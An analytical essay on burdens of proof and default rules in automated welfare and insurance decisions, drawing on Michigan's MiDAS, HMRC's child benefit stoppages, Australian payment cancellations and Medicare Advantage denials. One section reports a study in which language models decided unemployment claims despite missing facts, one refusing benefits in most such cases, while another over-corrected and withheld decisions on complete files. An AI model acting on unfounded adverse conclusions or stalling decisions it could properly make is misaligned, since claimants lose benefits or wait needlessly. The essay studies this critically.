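Disclosure helps the café worker only if the agency's letter reaches her and she answers it. Otherwise the agency may decide her case by default, whoever formally bears the burden of proof.

An agency must set three defaults: what happens if a letter goes unanswered, whether it keeps paying someone while it checks, and what its software does when a necessary fact is missing. It can be strict about one without being strict about the others. For example, an agency could stop a benefit after two unanswered letters without treating the silence as proof of fraud.

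### How silence became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS system, which used fixed rules, treated a failure to reply about as harshly as possible. According to Gilman, the state's unemployment agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it introduced the system in 2013.

The process began when a person's reported earnings didn't match MiDAS's figures. MiDAS spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Centrelink averaged annual income, so a man who lost his job partway through a quarter and truthfully reported no earnings afterwards would appear to have lied.

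The program then posted a questionnaire to his account on the agency's website and gave him ten days to answer. Because it searched six years of records, many of the people it questioned had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If they didn't answer within ten days, the program recorded fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

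Fraud depends on intent. If a person never saw the question, his failure to answer it is not evidence of what he intended years earlier.

After the finding, the agency sent a letter demanding money, without explaining the facts behind it. The agency often sent the letter to the wrong address, and sometimes sent no letter at all. People had 30 days to appeal, but most found out too late. The penalty could be 400 percent of the supposed overpayment, so $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The state seized tax refunds and wages to collect these debts, and the penalties it collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million.

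The few people who appealed in time came before judges who expected evidence. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". The agency could lose at a hearing for lack of proof, but its default kept most cases from reaching one.

The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent of them, or about 20,500, did not involve fraud. Gilman attributes this review to the agency, while a court opinion she quotes attributes it to the state's Auditor General. The review covered only some of the more than 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS made. If the reviewers began with the most doubtful cases, the error rate among the rest may have been lower. But Gilman also cites a 2017 news report that Michigan had reversed 44,000 fraud cases, so the problem extended beyond the cases in that review.

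The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. In 2017 the legislature required a person to take part in each finding, and the state refunded $20.8 million. Human involvement alone is a weak safeguard. A Centrelink officer handled Deanna Amato's file, but followed a script under which two missed calls led to a debt. The legislature also needed to say what an officer may conclude when nobody replies.

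### The lawsuits over MiDAS

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, people whom MiDAS had accused sued state officials and the companies that helped build the system. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them pursue one claim, that the defendants had deprived them of property without fair procedure.

The plaintiffs also wanted to sue on behalf of everyone affected, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused. It described a chain of automated steps, from the flag and the questionnaire to the finding, the notice and the collection of the debt. An employee could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire. This variation makes a systematic error harder to litigate, because the defendants can argue that each person's case was different. The Sixth Circuit ended the claims against the state officials in 2023, and two of the companies settled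 for $120,000 and $60,000.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, three former claimants sued the agency in Michigan's courts and first had to argue over whether they had sued in time. In 2019 the state's highest court held that Grant Bauserman and Teddy Broe had met the deadline but Karl Williams had not, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals. Williams therefore lost his chance to show that the agency had wrongly taken his money.

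In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the remaining plaintiffs could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* describes two exceptions. A person cannot claim damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The case settled for $20 million in 2024.

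These rulings concerned who could sue and for what, and did not decide who must prove fraud or how much an agency may infer from silence. They give an agency little guidance on choosing a default, although the prospect of paying damages is a good reason to choose carefully.

### Child benefit stopped before anyone asked

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC might not contact them again until the child turns 16. In 2025 it compared its records with Home Office air travel data to find parents who had moved abroad. Staff, not software, decided which payments to stop.

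The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how a fairly successful pilot went wrong when HMRC expanded it. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and removed people who were evidently still working in the UK. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61 percent of them ineligible. The full operation had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to check payroll records, so HMRC moved that check to the end of the process. The matching also covered absences from a five-year period instead of one year, which HMRC noticed only after starting.

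Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants when it first wrote to them. They had a month to prove they lived in the UK, and HMRC would end their benefit if they did not reply. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

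The travel data mainly recorded what passengers had told airlines before a flight, so it included people who never boarded. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, one family had no journey home to document because they had turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

Families in Northern Ireland often flew out of the UK and came home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, so the data did not record their return. In a September letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants HMRC investigated were entitled to the benefit. HMRC had wrongly flagged 90 percent of them, which it could have discovered by first checking a few dozen cases from each part of the country.

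By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants across the UK as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39 percent, ineligible. About 100 cases remained open.

### How much does silence prove?

Some of that 39 percent may be people who never replied. In January 2026 HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Another 5,600 had not responded to its letters or calls, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Marks's figures show ineligible claimants rising from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, but do not separate people HMRC showed to be abroad from people who never replied. If HMRC counted all 5,600 as ineligible, they would make up about three-fifths of the 9,600.

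Silence is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a parent whose payments stop has a strong reason to call, while a family that has moved to Spain may never see the letter. But the strength of that evidence depends on how well the agency asks.

Suppose 40 of 100 flagged families have left the country, and 36 of those 40 do not reply to the agency's letter. If the letter is short and only 6 of the 60 families still in the UK fail to answer, then 36 of the 42 families who did not reply have left, or 86 percent. If the letter is so demanding that 30 of the 60 fail to answer, the share falls to 36 of 66, or 55 percent. In both cases, the agency's records would show a travel match and no reply for each of these families. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants has already dropped by about 300 since February, as people asked it to reconsider.

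HMRC changed its approach within a month of noticing the problem. It ran a simpler payroll check on everyone whose payments it had stopped, and by mid-November it had restored payments to 5,327 families, more than a fifth of the total. It had stopped paying these families even though its own computers held evidence that they were working in the UK. HMRC also gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by phone.

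Since March 2026 HMRC has checked the payroll records first. It has added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and it excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to the Republic. It asks for travel documents and bank statements but no longer for letters from schools and doctors. Claimants have a month to answer before payments stop. HMRC then sends a second letter and allows another month before it decides whether to end the benefit.

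By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases under the new procedure and closed about 650, finding nearly half of those claimants ineligible. This rate is better than before, but it is preliminary. In the first operation HMRC mostly closed eligible families' cases before the others, so the share it finds ineligible could rise.

### An Australian program that ignored a new discretion

Australians on unemployment payments have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Someone who repeatedly fails to complete them enters a penalty stage, where a third failure can lead to cancellation of their payments. If that happens, they go four weeks without payment and have to apply again.

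The statute puts the burden of persuasion on her. The penalty applies if she "does not satisfy the Secretary" that she had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, an official who was not satisfied had to impose it. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

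The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the responsible agencies did not change their procedures or software to reflect a new discretion over cancelling payments. When an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the program cancelled the payment at once, although nobody had considered the facts relevant to that discretion. It did this to 964 people before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

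In the penalty stage, payments stopped as soon as an employment services company reported that a job seeker had failed to meet a requirement, but people in the earlier stages had five business days to respond first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) called the immediate suspension unfair and recommended the same five days for everyone. Officials had investigated 18,170 of these reported failures and rejected 27 percent, about 4,900, because of what they learned from talking to the job seekers. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do.

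DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000 in compensation. The Ombudsman still criticised the process because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove what the unlawful cancellation had cost them.

### When a language model lacks a fact

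A fixed-rule program needs an instruction for handling missing information, even a bad one, but a language model can produce a confident answer without one. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested how often models do this with unemployment claims.

The researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado law with help from the state's labour department, which gave them its training materials for human adjudicators. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56 percent of the questions, and the correct response to these was that nobody could decide yet.

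In one example, a worker quits after the employer cuts the pay from $35 an hour to $25. Eligibility depends partly on whether the worker objected to the cut. If the file does not contain that fact, an adjudicator should ask.

The researchers gave the same law and guidance to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. They first used an ordinary prompt, then told three of the models to withhold a decision if critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

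| Model | Ordinary prompt, all facts given | Ordinary prompt, facts missing | Cautious prompt, all facts given | Cautious prompt, facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | not reported | not reported |

With the ordinary prompt, the models scored only 15 percent on average when facts were missing. Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68 percent of those cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. An agency that acted on such a refusal would make the claimant bear the risk of a missing fact before anyone asked her about it.

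The cautious prompt helped, but GPT 5.2 over-corrected in response. It withheld decisions much more often when facts were missing, but its accuracy on complete files fell from 85 to 68 percent. A claimant with a complete file might then wait while officials looked for facts they did not need.

The researchers got better results by dividing the work into three steps. The first lists everything the law requires, the second compares each item with the file and marks what is missing, and the third checks both before allowing a decision. The researchers told the model not to assume that an unmentioned fact does not exist, or that missing information favours either side. Using this evidence checklist, Sonnet 4.5 was right 89 percent of the time, both when the facts were complete and when some were missing. When the researchers merged the three steps into one, overall accuracy fell to 78 percent.

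Real files are messier than these questions because employers and workers contradict each other, and it may be unclear which facts matter. Gaps are also more common in practice. The researchers cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims. If 870 of every 1,000 claims lacked a critical fact, Sonnet 4.5 with the ordinary prompt would decide about 800 of them too early. The checklist would reduce that to about 96, which is still many premature decisions.

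The study does not cover the stronger models that the developers have since released. Afane and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which larger models were no better at declining to answer, so the newer ones may not do better either. An agency can test its own model on the published questions.

An agency that uses a checklist still needs a rule about the burden of persuasion. If the agency asks the worker and the employer whether the worker objected, and neither can prove the answer, the rule decides who loses. The checklist only ensures that the agency asks before applying the rule.

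### When an agency may act on silence

Agencies have good reasons for wanting firm defaults. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, often with stolen identities. A thief will not confirm the theft, and the money is usually gone by the time the agency proves it. Deadlines also matter because officials who keep every file open have less time for people waiting for a first payment. Recovering an overpayment from a family that has emigrated may cost more than the family owes.

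These are mostly reasons to stop the next payment, but they do not justify finding that someone committed fraud six years ago. The agency loses nothing further by taking time to establish an old debt properly.

Even for current payments, continuing to pay during a check often costs little. At 2026 rates, child benefit is £27.05 a week for one child and £44.95 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for four more weeks would have cost HMRC roughly £1.0 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC estimates the operation saved £60 million. For a small fraction of those savings, it could have kept paying about 14,400 eligible families while it waited for their replies.

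When an agency suspects that a new claimant has stolen someone's identity, it makes sense to verify the identity before paying, because a large first payment may be impossible to recover and nobody yet depends on it. Someone already living on a benefit does depend on it, which is why *Goldberg* requires a hearing before welfare stops. Collecting a disputed debt too early can be expensive for the agency as well. Michigan agreed to a $55 million settlement with people who had to repay supposed fraud debts before their appeals were over.

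A second attempt at contact should use a different channel, because another message in an account nobody opens is of little use. Centrelink kept sending letters to a house that Deanna Amato had left. A phone call takes staff time, but so does answering the calls that follow a bad letter. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from the families whose payments it had stopped.

An agency should also not be allowed to base an adverse finding on silence alone. If it had dated payroll records showing that the café worker under-reported, it could still establish her debt without a reply, because the finding would rest on those records. If it had only a yearly total, it would have to ask the employer or drop the claim.

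The obvious objection to this is that someone who knows she was overpaid could throw the letter away and hope that the agency finds nothing else. But the agency could still stop a current payment after a second contact, which gives anyone on a benefit a reason to answer. A tribunal may reasonably hold her silence against her if the agency can show that she received a clear question and has the records to answer it, but should not if the agency can show only that it posted a letter.

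Some people will miss even a second contact because they are in hospital, have moved or cannot read the letter. A late reply should therefore reopen the case, at least until the agency can show that it lost evidence because of the delay. If the café worker finds the debt two years later and produces bank statements that match her reported shifts, the agency should have to consider them. It was itself relying on a five-year-old tax record, so a two-year delay is not a good reason to reject her evidence.

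## Calculating which allocation does less harm

Any rule about the burden of proof leaves some mistakes uncorrected. The agency may fail to collect money the café worker owes if it must prove her debt, but she may pay money she does not owe if she must disprove it. The better rule depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### When to act on an uncertain claim

Suppose p is the probability that she owes the $3,000, C1 is the cost of collecting a false debt, and C2 is the cost of missing a true one. If the agency collects, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it drops the claim, the expected cost is p × C2. Collecting does less harm when the first figure is smaller than the second, which is true when

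p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the "more likely than not" standard. If claiming a debt that isn't owed does three times as much harm as missing one that is, the agency should be more than 75 percent sure that the debt is owed before claiming it.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares the problem to medicine. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one, as well as whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. Kaplow suspects that lawyers like the 50 percent line mainly because it is an obvious place to draw one. He adds that high stakes do not by themselves justify a stricter standard, because they often increase the harm from both kinds of error. Wrongly claiming that someone owes $30,000 does more harm than wrongly claiming $3,000,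 but the public also loses more when the agency misses a real debt of that size.

One kind of error can do much more harm than the other. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a walker costing about $112. The insurer refused because it had supplied a cane within the past five years, although Medicare had no such rule. Approving an unnecessary walker would have wasted about $112. If wrongly refusing one does ten times as much harm on average, because some patients fall, the insurer should refuse only when it is more than 91 percent sure that the patient does not need it.

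The harm from errors about debts is harder to measure. The café worker loses $3,000 if she pays a false debt, but the government gains it, so an economist might count only the further harm, such as missed rent and weeks of worry. If the government misses a true debt, the debtor keeps the money, and the further harm is that other people may stop reporting their wages. Someone on a low income usually suffers more from losing $3,000 than the public does, so C1 is probably larger than C2 in most benefit cases.

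### How the U.S. Supreme Court has divided the risk

In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a burden of proof can harm people the state never accuses. California offered veterans a property-tax exemption if they swore they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser and others refused, and the state's procedure required them to prove they qualified. The Court held that the state had to produce sufficient proof before it could use a tax to restrict speech. Justice Brennan reasoned that all litigation has a margin of error, so people who must prove their speech is lawful will also avoid some lawful speech. Kaplow calls this kind of effect "chilling". Someone who does not claim a benefit they are entitled to, for fear of a debt letter five years later, is in a similar position. But the decision protects speech, and it did not stop states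 from making taxpayers prove ordinary facts.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence because he had much more to lose from a mistake than the state did. For ordinary money disputes between private parties, the Court thought "more likely than not" was enough, since society has only "a minimal concern with the outcome". Kaplow replies that if that were true, it would be hard to see why civil courts exist. The Court's reasoning is even less convincing for benefit debts, where the government is one of the parties.

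*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) applied the *Mathews* factors to New York's procedure for permanently ending parents' rights to their children. Five justices required clear and convincing evidence because, in their view, a wrong decision against the parents would destroy a family, while a wrong decision in their favour would usually preserve an uneasy situation that the state could revisit. The four dissenters gave more weight to the child's need for a stable home, which amounts to a higher C2 in the formula. The majority also said that a standard of proof must suit the general run of cases, because reviewing individual cases afterwards cannot make up for the wrong standard. That is a good reason to consider all 10,000 people a program flags, not only those who appeal.

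### Ten thousand flags

The formula assumes a fixed amount of evidence, but the burden of proof also affects how much evidence people gather. Suppose a data-matching program flags 10,000 people for debts of $3,000 each, and 7,000 of the debts are real and 3,000 are false.

If the individual bears the burden, each debt stands unless the person contests it and wins. Suppose 20 percent of the 3,000 wrongly flagged people contest their debts and 80 percent of those win. Then 480 false debts are cancelled and 2,520 stand. For simplicity, this assumes that nobody overturns a true debt.

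If the agency bears the burden, it must prove each debt before it sends a demand. Suppose its checks catch 90 percent of the false flags, but it fails to prove 10 percent of the true debts. Then 300 false debts stand and the agency cannot collect 700 true ones.

The total harm is 2,520 × C1 if the individual bears the burden of proof and 300 × C1 + 700 × C2 if the agency does. Putting the burden on the agency does less harm if 2,220 × C1 is more than 700 × C2, which means that a false debt does more than about 0.32 times as much harm as a missed true one. Even someone who thought a false debt only half as bad as a missed true one should prefer to put the burden on the agency, before counting the cost of the checks.

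The earlier formula seems to give a different answer. If the flag is the only evidence, p is 70 percent, so the agency should collect unless a false debt does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a missed true one. That is correct if the only alternative is to drop all 10,000 claims. But the agency can usually check the claims first, which makes collecting on the flag alone much harder to justify.

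The result also depends on the contest rate among people with false debts.

| Wrongly flagged people who contest | False debts left under the individual's burden | Agency's burden is better if a false debt costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,880 | 0.27 of a missed true debt |
| 20% | 2,520 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 1,080 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 600 | 2.33 |

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, putting the burden of proof on the individual does less harm only if more than 83 percent of wrongly flagged people contest the decision.

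The cost of checking flags narrows the gap. Suppose each mistake costs $3,000. Putting the burden on the individual then does $7.56 million of harm, and putting it on the agency does $3 million, so the agency could spend up to $456 checking each flag before its allocation did more harm. If a check costs $100, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.47. For debts of $300, the most the agency could spend on each check falls to about $46. Putting the burden on the individual also produces at least 600 hearings here. At $500 each, they would add $30 to what the agency could spend on each check.

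Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. If a $500,000 study of the matching program cut the cost of checking each flag from $100 to $50, it would pay for itself after 10,000 flags.

### British housing benefit

The 70 percent in the example is invented, and real systems can do much worse. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to choose "high risk" housing benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two out of three reviewed claims were for the wrong amount. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), based on data the campaign group obtained from the department, reports that after three years of ordinary use, only one in three were.

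With the pilot's figure and the other assumptions unchanged, it would be better for the agency to bear the burden of proof if a false debt did more than 0.27 times as much harm as a missed true one. The threshold drops to 0.07 with the later figure, and would be about 0.01 for Michigan's system, which had a 93 percent error rate. Some of the wrong amounts may also have been underpayments, in which case fewer than a third of the flags pointed to a debt.

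The housing benefit flags led to reviews rather than automatic debts, so a mistaken flag did less harm than in the example. Big Brother Watch puts the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 for each of the 200,000 people. At that price, checking 10,000 flags would cost as much as losing about 73 debts of £3,000. The estimate presumably leaves out the time people spent looking for documents.

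Qian (2025), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, reports that the UK's data protection regulator found no evidence that the algorithms had caused people in the benefits system undue harm or financial loss. That is a fair point in favour of flagging people and then checking their cases, but not of stopping payments or issuing debts before anyone has checked, which is the practice the article's title criticises.

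A system can be useful even when a low share of its flags are correct. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes a machine-learning model used to detect fraud in requests for universal credit advances. DWP found it about three times as effective as picking claims at random. If 5 percent of random claims were fraudulent, 15 percent of the flagged ones might be. That list would help an investigator, but 85 percent of the people on it would be innocent.

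A high share of correct flags can be misleading too. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds tickets by flipping a coin. Since paying the meter makes no difference, nobody pays, and everyone the court convicts is guilty. By contrast, if a system deters nearly all fraud, most of the few people it flags may be honest. An agency therefore needs to know how its rule changes people's behaviour, as well as how many of its flags are correct.

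### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The largest set of figures on contested decisions comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health coverage to older and disabled Americans. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they may profit from refusing care. They require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many services. Both staff and software take part in these decisions, and the figures do not separate the two. An insurer's incentives also differ from a benefit agency's, so the figures are only a rough guide.

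Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to the health policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

Appeals reversed only about 9 percent of all denials, and nobody reconsidered the 88.5 percent that patients did not appeal, so the reversal rate does not show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. The error rate would be 9 percent at most if all the unappealed denials were correct, and could be as high as 98 percent if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate cannot narrow that range, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal.

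The inspector general's investigation narrowed it by drawing a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed the files and estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,630 that week. This figure is still somewhat uncertain because the regulator's guidance did not make clear when insurers could add their own medical criteria.

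KFF reports that patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed about 6 percent of all denials. If every reversal corrected one of the mistaken denials, which the inspector general put at 13 percent of the total, appeals fixed almost half of the mistakes. The real share was probably lower, since some patients won by supplying a missing document.

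These figures give a less one-sided result than those for housing benefit. Of 10,000 denials, 1,300 would be wrong, and appeals might correct 600 and leave 700. If insurers had to prove each denial, with checks as good as those in the earlier example, they would leave 130 wrong denials but pay for 870 services that Medicare does not cover. Putting the burden on insurers therefore does less harm only if a wrong denial is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong approval. Wrongly denying the walker would easily be that harmful, but wrongly denying a routine scan might not be.

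Reversal rates also vary for reasons unrelated to how many mistakes insurers make. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients appealed 18 percent of denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. For two other kinds of care after a hospital stay, the reversal rates were 36 and 43 percent, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

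The next stage of review also matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but only 47 percent in Medicaid managed care. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to concede earlier. Medicaid has no such automatic medical review. A low reversal rate can therefore mean either that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers did not examine them closely.

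Benefit agencies already know how to take a random sample. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* says the department selected about 12,900 claims at random and asked claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements. The department uses the results to estimate how much it pays wrongly. The same method would show how many of its debts are false.

### Who can find the evidence most cheaply

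Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which allocation keeps down the cost of producing evidence. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides can get the same evidence, know what it shows, and can afford to present it. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side presents nothing. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is therefore the probability that the side is right, multiplied by what it would spend to prove its case.

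Suppose producing pay records costs $100, whether the agency or the individual does it. If 70 percent of the flags are right, the average cost is $70 a case when the agency has the burden of proof and $30 when the individual does, so the individual should have it. If only a third are right, the costs are about $33 and $67, so the agency should have it.

Differences in access to evidence can reverse the answer. If the agency can look up payroll records for $5, its average cost at 70 percent is only $3.50. Hay and Spier use the same kind of difference to explain why taxpayers bear the burden of proof. They cite *Portillo*, although the court in that case did not let the IRS rely on that burden for the disputed cash.

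They also calculate how strong the first sign of wrongdoing should be before the burden shifts to the accused. If 90 percent of people obey the law and the accuser's evidence costs 50 percent more than the accused's, the accuser should still present evidence first unless the sign is more than six times as likely to appear when someone has broken the law as when they haven't. Averaging would often fall short of that threshold for casual workers.

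The model assumes that an innocent person who bears the burden will produce the evidence and win, so it works best for people who have their records and can afford to use them. In the worked example, however, 2,400 of the 3,000 wrongly flagged people never contest. Placing the burden on individuals saves the cost of these people's evidence, but only because they accept debts they do not owe.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, asks instead which rule best encourages good behaviour before any dispute begins, and concludes that the burden should fall on the side whose conduct is not in question. If the dispute is about whether the café worker reported honestly, the agency should bear the burden. But if it is about whether the agency tested its software, the same reasoning would put the burden on her, and she could not meet it without the agency's test results.

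### Who can repair the program

Only the agency or its contractor can correct the software, so it matters whether false flags cost the agency anything. If the individual bears the burden of proof, the 2,520 false debts in the example bring in $7.56 million if everyone pays, and the agency would lose that income by fixing the program. If the agency bears the burden, each false flag it catches costs $100 to check and brings in nothing, so the agency saves money by making fewer of them.

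Appeals are least likely to expose small errors. In one of the inspector general's cases, an insurer's system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and refused to pay a $108 claim. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file. It then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. Few providers would spend hours appealing over $108, but the insurer could look for the fault in all the claims at once.

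### When the individual should bear the burden

Someone who thinks the individual should bear the burden can accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that an agency with the burden would fail to prove only 10 percent of true debts. Many benefit recipients do casual work for cash, and an agency may have no way to prove what they earned. If it failed to prove half of the 7,000 true debts, putting the burden on the agency would do less harm only if a false debt were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a missed true one. People would also learn that the agency drops cases without records, and some would stop keeping them. The number of true debts might then rise from 7,000 to 8,000 the following year.

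The National Audit Office reports DWP's estimate that reviewing 1.15 million universal credit claims had saved £581 million by March 2025, or about £505 a claim. If an agency cannot recover money, it cannot spend it on other claimants, most of whom are poor too. On this view, asking someone to look for a bank statement is a modest demand to make in order to keep the system solvent and claims honest.

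The numbers support this argument when the system is very accurate, the person can easily get the evidence, and a mistake is easy to undo. Suppose a program charges 10,000 late-filing penalties and is right about 98 percent of them. Anyone who filed on time has a dated receipt, so 60 percent of the 200 wrongly charged people object, and 80 percent of those win. That leaves 104 false penalties. If the agency had to prove every case, and again succeeded in 90 percent of the true cases and 10 percent of the false ones, it would leave 20 false penalties but lose 980 true ones. A false penalty would have to do nearly 12 times as much harm as a missed true one to justify requiring that proof.

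Putting the burden on the individual could also do less harm when few people contest their debts, if the agency learned from the challenges it lost. In the main example, 480 successful challenges might reveal a fault that explains the other 2,520 false debts. If the agency cancelled those debts too, it would clear everyone wrongly charged without losing the 700 true debts. But Centrelink kept using income averaging even after losing cases in the tribunal.

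## Testing the system and correcting errors across many cases

Suppose the café worker appeals and the tribunal cancels her $3,000 debt. The tribunal normally cannot order the agency to change the program or review anyone else's file, so other shift workers still owe money because of the same mistake. Correcting their debts requires a different kind of burden, one that makes the agency show that the program works and act on the errors it finds.

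### Why one appeal corrects one debt

Engstrom and Ho's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) describes the problem in American disability benefits. A court can reverse a refusal it finds improper, but the claimant has little chance of getting anything more. Their example is Insight, software that checks disability decisions for quality problems. If Insight could not interpret evidence about balance in people with chronic back pain, one claimant might win her benefits while the program kept missing similar evidence in other cases. Engstrom and Ho would also let her ask for the program to be corrected.

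Under British law, an error in benefits decisions can continue to affect other claimants even after an appeal reveals it. When a court or the Upper Tribunal rules that officials have misread benefits law, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally allows other claimants to gain only from the date of the ruling. For earlier periods, officials decide their cases as if the mistaken reading had been right. This limits the cost of an unexpected judgment, but people lose money because they trusted the department's calculation.

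### Quality control as due process

In 1974 the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* that hearings alone could not make welfare decisions accurate, since most claimants never have a hearing. An agency that owes people fair decisions should therefore have to measure its own accuracy and correct the errors it finds.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, had already drawn on Mashaw's research. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) called on agencies to build statistical systems for checking how accurate, timely and fair their decisions were. It asked them to measure separately whether officials had gathered enough evidence, decided correctly on that evidence and followed the right procedure. The check on evidence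 would have flagged the café worker's debt, because nobody had asked the café for its pay records.

Engstrom and Ho adapt the idea to machine learning under the name "prospective benchmarking". When an agency adopts a tool, it sets aside a random group of cases for officials to decide without the tool, and compares the results. The choice has to be random. The Social Security Administration once compared branches that had volunteered to use a new method of grouping cases with branches that had refused, so nobody could tell whether the method or a more motivated manager had reduced the errors. The comparison also works if a vendor keeps its model secret, because it needs only the results.

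Engstrom and Ho admit that officials who are used to a tool may look only for the problems it flags and so miss any others. Officials who fear for their jobs may also take unusual care over the test cases. Including people on the checking team who worked at the agency before the tool arrived would help with the first problem.

### What the agency should have to show

Before using a program, the agency should have to validate it on cases like those it will decide. Past decisions are a poor standard for this because an agency that refused a claim rarely learned whether the person was eligible. A program can match the old refusals perfectly and repeat their mistakes. Officials therefore need to fully investigate a fresh random sample of claims, including those they would otherwise have refused.

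Once the program is running, the agency should keep drawing random samples of cases, because the law, the software and the applicants change. Officials should decide the sampled cases without seeing the program's answer. The agency should publish the error rate, and if it finds a fault, it should have to look for everyone else the fault affected.

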